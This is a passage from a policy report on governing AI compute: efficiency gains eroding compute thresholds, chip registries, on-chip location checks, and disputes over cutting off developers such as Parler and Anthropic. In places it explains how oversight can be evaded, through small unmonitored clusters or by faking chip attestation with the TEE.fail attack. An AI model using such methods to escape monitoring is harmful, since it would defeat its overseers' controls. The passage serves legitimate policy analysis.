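| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a 2024 study | 2 to 6 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 times, or 9 times for the most efficient models |
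| Epoch AI, February 2026 | About 10 times |
| MIRI | About 60 times |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' abilities with their training compute and release dates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes only models that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model, which helps explain its higher estimate.

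Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the most useful single estimate, because it considers the earlier estimates together and includes all stages of training. Its 80% range is still 2 to 50 times a year. The data is poor because few developers disclose their training compute and some tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

Suppose a certain dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to reach in December 2026, exactly California's threshold. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

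10<sup>26</sup> ÷ g<sup>t</sup> FLOPs

| Yearly fall (g) | FLOPs needed in December 2027 | FLOPs needed in December 2028 | Trainium3 chips for a 100-day run in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 2,900 |
| 10 times | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | About 115 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 5 |

The chip numbers assume 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. In the middle case, a run that takes about 11,500 chips today would fit into one 144-chip UltraServer two years later. It would also be far below the November export rule's limit of about 600 Trainium3 chips. In the slowest case, the run would still need thousands of chips, and a regulator could keep up by lowering the threshold every few years.

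*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must lower their thresholds as methods improve, and that small, unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough to train the models those thresholds are meant to cover. A lower threshold also covers many more developers, most of them harmless. Marin, an open project with ten full-time staff, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the model uses 23 billion parameters per token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. That is a quarter of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, so a tenfold cut would bring Marin under those rules.

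Small developers may benefit less than these estimates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain comes from a few methods that help more at larger scale. For example, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. However, the experiments were tiny compared with real training runs, so extrapolating from them is risky.

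Another part of the gain comes from better data, including data that stronger models generate. A small developer can use this generated data only after someone else has trained the stronger model. The first developer to reach a new capability will therefore usually still need a very large training run, and a threshold can give regulators some warning before cheaper copies appear.

A leading developer's newest model may use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. Thresholds based on training compute also don't account for the gains from letting a finished model reason for longer. Heim and colleagues suggest adding other criteria, such as the type of training data, how many people use a model and how far it can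 act without supervision.

### Registering chips and data centers

A chip registry would record who owns advanced AI chips and every later sale or transfer. Heim and colleagues propose combining one with spot checks of data centers. The United States has no general chip registry. Exporters must file reports on some shipments, but a company that buys chips for a data center in Texas normally doesn't have to tell the government.

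Custom chips complicate a registry based on sales. Google doesn't sell itself the TPUs it installs in its own data centers, so the registry would have to include deliveries from manufacturers and design partners, such as Broadcom. Because TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, its production records could be used to check everyone else's reports.

Such a registry would help most with developers that own or lease their chips. A regulator could see which companies have enough hardware for a frontier training run and ask what they use it for. The registry would not show what the chips are doing, and it would be little help against small runs, because thousands of organizations own a few hundred chips.

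Governments can also register data centers by their power use. The EU already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. A frontier cluster uses hundreds of times that much power, so an extra question about AI chips would be a small burden for its operator. Companies may object more to losing secrecy, since rivals and investors would value knowing exactly how many Trainium chips Amazon has installed.

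### Pooling the providers' records

If a developer splits training among several cloud providers, an authority could add up the providers' records. Suppose three providers report that the same customer used 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for training. Each figure is below 10<sup>26</sup>, but the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The authority could then ask the customer whether it trained one model or several.

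The providers would need a common way to identify customers, including subsidiaries and resellers, and would have to send the data to a government body or another neutral party. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft exchanged these records directly, they would learn about each other's largest customers, which could break competition law. Heim and colleagues call for a system that compares the records without revealing them to the other companies. There are few enough customers that a government could start with a confidential quarterly form.

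Pooling doesn't cover companies that train on their own chips unless those companies must also report. Their figures would again be self-reported, but an authority could check them against a chip registry and the site's electricity use.

### Functions built into chips

Chips could supply some of this evidence themselves. Nvidia has published more about such functions than Google or Amazon.

| Function | Nvidia | TPU and Trainium |
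|---|---|---|
| Location check | Optional software, first for Blackwell chips | Google reportedly tracks its own chips; no public equivalent for Trainium is known |
| Signed statement about the software or settings in use | Available since the H100 | Google uses one in a private AI service; AWS offers one for the server |
| Signed record of total computation | No known product | No known product |

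Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built the location software and that customers could choose whether to install it. The software estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip answers a message from a server whose location is known. A signal takes about 10 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

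The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported chips. These checks can help detect smuggling, but they don't show who uses a chip remotely or for what purpose. Google's tracking, which Reuters described in May 2025, is for the company's own security and gives outsiders no evidence.

The signed statements that an H100 can produce are closer to what a regulator of training would need. They can prove that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with approved firmware, but the chip does not keep a signed count of all the operations it has performed. In November 2025, Google announced a service that processes users' private data on TPUs in a protected environment that the users' devices can verify. This suggests that TPUs could support similar proofs for regulators, although Google built the service to reassure users.

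Security is the biggest weakness of these functions. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. With those keys, they could also fake the protection of Nvidia's confidential GPUs. The attack requires physical access to the server. This is a tolerable risk when a cloud company is checking a customer who never enters the building, but a serious one when a government is checking Google or SpaceXAI, which have full access to their own machines. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

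Nvidia opposes mandatory controls. In August 2025, it published a statement against "kill switches" and "backdoors", arguing that hackers could also use any hidden way to control a chip. China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier to explain whether its H20 chip contained such functions. A location check doesn't need the power to shut down a chip, but foreign buyers may not trust that it lacks that power, and some could choose Chinese chips instead. Detailed records of where chips are and how hard they work would also reveal private details of a customer's business to whoever collects them.

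Software such as Nvidia's location check is fairly cheap because it can be added to chips already in use. A secure meter for counting operations would need new circuits, and a chip takes years to design. Once ready, the meter would spread quickly. If yearly additions of AI compute keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the chips sold in any one year will make up about 60% of the world total by the end of that year. After the first year of sales, the remaining 40% would have no meter, and that would still be more compute than the whole world had a year and a half earlier.

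## Who should be able to cut off a developer's compute?

Cloud providers already cut off customers under their own terms of service, in one case with little more than a day's notice. In February 2026, the US defense secretary announced a ban that, read literally, would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from supplying Anthropic. The three companies kept working with Anthropic, and a federal judge later ruled the ban unlawful. Neither US nor EU law has a procedure designed for deciding when a provider must stop an AI developer's work.

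### Parler and Unit 8200

On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. Amazon made the decision alone. Over several weeks it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and it concluded that Parler could not remove such posts fast enough to comply with Amazon's terms.

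Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach and that Amazon wanted to help Twitter, a competitor of Parler's and another Amazon customer. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the contract probably allowed an immediate suspension and that Parler had hardly any evidence of a plot with Twitter. Parler said at least six large hosting companies had turned it down. It returned on February 15 with SkySilk, a small cloud company in California, after about five weeks offline.

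Microsoft took longer to act against Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On September 25, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company relied on its own business records and did not look at the unit's files.

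By then, the unit had moved its data. The Guardian reported that the unit took up to 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data center within days of the first article and planned to put the data in Amazon's cloud.

A frontier developer could not replace a training cluster as easily as Parler replaced its ordinary servers. But with even a short warning it could save its model, because copying 20 terabytes of training state over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

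### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those limits. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces both posts.

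Hegseth's ban would have covered most of Anthropic's computing power, because it came from companies that also work for the military. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022, and SpaceX launches military satellites. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said on a Lawfare podcast that the broadest reading of the ban was "effectively a death sentence" for Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would also have to sell their shares in the company, according to Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026). Both men later filed briefs in the case, and Ball's supported Anthropic.

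The formal designations of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which followed in March, were much narrower.

| Measure | What it covers | Would it stop cloud companies from supplying Anthropic? | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies' own use of Claude | No | August: agencies that carried it out acted unlawfully |
| Hegseth's post | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Yes, if read literally | August: unlawful |
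| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Purchases for national security systems | No | August: unlawful |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Anthropic's products in Pentagon procurement | No | September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon's notice applied only to Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense work. Google and Amazon said Claude would remain available to their other customers, according to the broadcaster KQ2.

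In court, the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity. But he never withdrew the post, and Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud provider might drop a developer to protect its military business even if no law required it to. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to another model for a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

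### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms.

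The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which reviewed the other designation, was more deferential. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

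On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

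### The argument for using a few providers

Having few compute providers helps regulators, because their rules need to reach only those firms. Heim and colleagues would let providers refuse service to a developer that lacks a required license, or disable a model that spreads from computer to computer. They point out that cloud companies are already legally required to report images of child sexual abuse and, in some countries, to restrict terrorist content.

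Others want governments to control the chips more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so they would accept a very large loss of commercial freedom to be able to halt training.

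The cases support part of this argument. Amazon showed that a provider can shut down a large customer in about a day, and stopping a training job is technically no harder. But Microsoft learned from journalists what Unit 8200 was storing. Although providers can often recognize training from the outside, they cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. A regulator would therefore need evidence from the developer, its staff or outside testers to know which run to stop.

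Shutting down one provider would also do little to stop a finished model that runs on several clouds. Anthropic serves Claude from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so an order to withdraw a model would have to reach all of them, as well as the sites Anthropic leases directly. The power to cut off compute is therefore most useful during training, before the model has been copied to many places.

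### The argument against

Critics object first to letting private companies decide. After Amazon suspended Parler, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Beyond Platforms* (2021) that infrastructure companies should be especially reluctant to police their customers. A social network can delete one post, whereas a hosting company usually has to take down the whole site. Similarly, a cloud provider that objects to one AI experiment may be able to stop it only by suspending the developer's entire account, including harmless research and the service that earns the developer's revenue.

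The providers also compete with the developers they would police. In May 2026, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceXAI reserved the right to take back the chips it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm and called this "a new form of supply chain risk". Euronews (2026) noted that the condition was missing from the press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract.

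SpaceXAI hardly needs such a clause. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* explains that the company can already cancel on 90 days' notice and reclaim the chips if it needs them for Grok. A rule that required good reasons for a safety cutoff would therefore leave a large gap if it ignored ordinary commercial termination, because a provider with a weak safety case could decline to renew the contract.

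No cloud company is known to have cut off an AI developer to help its own models, and Parler's similar accusation failed. This could plausibly happen, but the evidence for government pressure is much stronger.

Hegseth's post is the clearest example. Compute is easy to regulate because it has few suppliers, and for the same reason one official could threaten nearly all of Anthropic's computing power at once. Governments can also affect foreign companies through their suppliers. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

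The Pentagon's supporters also worry about dependence on a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". An AI developer could say much the same about its cloud provider, and its position is weaker than the Pentagon's. Undisputed evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic could not access or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, whereas a cloud company can switch off a rented cluster at any time.

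The Pentagon was also able to replace Anthropic fairly quickly. By mid-June, it said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026). A developer that lost its largest training cluster probably wouldn't find another in less than four months, because suppliers sell most large clusters years in advance.

### Public and shared compute

A third group wants governments to provide computing power so that access does not depend on a few companies. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option for cloud computing alongside stricter rules for private providers. They compare it to public services that compete with private ones, such as the postal service.

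Existing programs are small compared with the hyperscalers. The table assumes that a machine runs at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic and does nothing else.

| Public machine | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | About 5,400 | 268 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | About 24,000 | 61 |
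| Solstice, United States (announced October 2025) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells | About 250,000 | 6 |

Isambard-AI and JUPITER, which both opened fully in 2025, together have about 0.6% as much computing power as Google owned at the end of that year. JUPITER could in principle train a model at California's threshold in two months, but climate scientists, physicists and all other users would lose access during that time. A committee normally divides a public supercomputer's capacity among many projects, awarding each a limited number of hours.

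Solstice would be large enough for serious frontier work, but the US Department of Energy is building it with Oracle and Nvidia, mainly for scientific research. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" of similar size, with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Public funders and private investors would share the cost.

Other programs pay for access to chips that private companies own. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on clouds run by companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. India's program rents GPUs from Indian data center companies, and by late 2025 it offered more than 38,000 of them at about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. These programs make compute cheaper for universities and startups, but the companies that own the chips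 can still cut off their access.

The research groups AI Now and Data & Society made a similar objection to the American plan in *Democratize AI?* (2021), warning that a national resource built on commercial clouds could strengthen the large companies it was supposed to counterbalance.

Government ownership would also let officials cut off a developer for political reasons. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. If the government had owned most of the country's AI chips, he could also have ordered them to stop providing compute to Anthropic. Public compute would protect developers better if a university consortium or independent agency ran it under published rules. California's SB 53 set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to be housed within the University of California if possible. The group's report is due by January 1, 2027,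 and the state would still have to find the money to build the cluster.

### Safeguards

The cases suggest that neither a provider nor a minister should have the final say. A public body could decide when a safety cutoff is justified, because it can publish its rules and has no competing model to sell. Providers would carry out its orders, which a court could overturn. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards for such controls. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky use of computing power, so that no single official or company controls it.

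Written procedures are of limited use unless a court enforces them. Before making a designation under § 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, explain in writing why less intrusive measures would not work, and notify Congress. Hegseth announced his decision before taking these steps, and the government later conceded procedural errors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped the measures after 27 days. If Amazon and Google had immediately obeyed Hegseth's post, Anthropic would have been without their chips for most of a month.

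Judge Lin said the government should have notified the company, disclosed the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. The Constitution requires these steps unless there is an urgent reason to skip them, but this duty binds only the government. If Amazon cuts off a customer on its own initiative, the customer has to rely on its contract, as Parler had to. Lawmakers could give large compute customers a similar right against providers. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over prohibited content, but a refusal to host a training run would probably fall outside that rule.

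Advance notice is risky in an emergency because a developer could copy its model to another cloud within the hour. US courts handle similar situations with temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side and normally expire after 14 days. A compute order could work the same way. The provider would pause the run, preserve its saved state and block outgoing copies while a judge or regulator heard from the developer.

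Even a short pause would be expensive. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about $107 million a day. Stopping a tenth of its capacity for 14 days would waste around $150 million, in addition to the delay. A law could require the government to compensate developers for unjustified orders, which would discourage careless ones. That requirement could also make officials too reluctant to act when the danger is real, so the compensation might need a limit.

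Separating a provider's oversight staff from its model business would address a different risk, the misuse of information. US regulators have required a similar separation in the electricity industry since 1996. Power companies that own transmission lines must keep the staff who operate the lines apart from those who sell electricity, so that the company can't use what it learns about competitors' deliveries to win their customers. Amazon's compute oversight team could likewise report to an outside regulator, with a legal ban on sharing customers' training data or schedules with the teams that build Amazon's models.

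Separation would not stop Amazon's senior managers from favoring their own models when they allocate scarce chips. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider stronger measures, including a duty to serve competitors on equal terms and a ban on owning businesses at several levels of the AI industry. The equal-terms duty would also make it harder to disguise a refusal as a commercial decision. But a regulator would have to judge whether two contracts for different chips, delivery dates and quantities offered equal terms. Google also could no longer put Gemini first when TPUs are scarce.

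American safeguards may also give foreign developers little protection. Judge Lin noted that some foreign companies lack due process rights under the US Constitution, so a French or Indian developer might have no right to a hearing before the US government tells its cloud provider to cut it off. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It offered to put that promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission, but not into its contracts with private AI developers.
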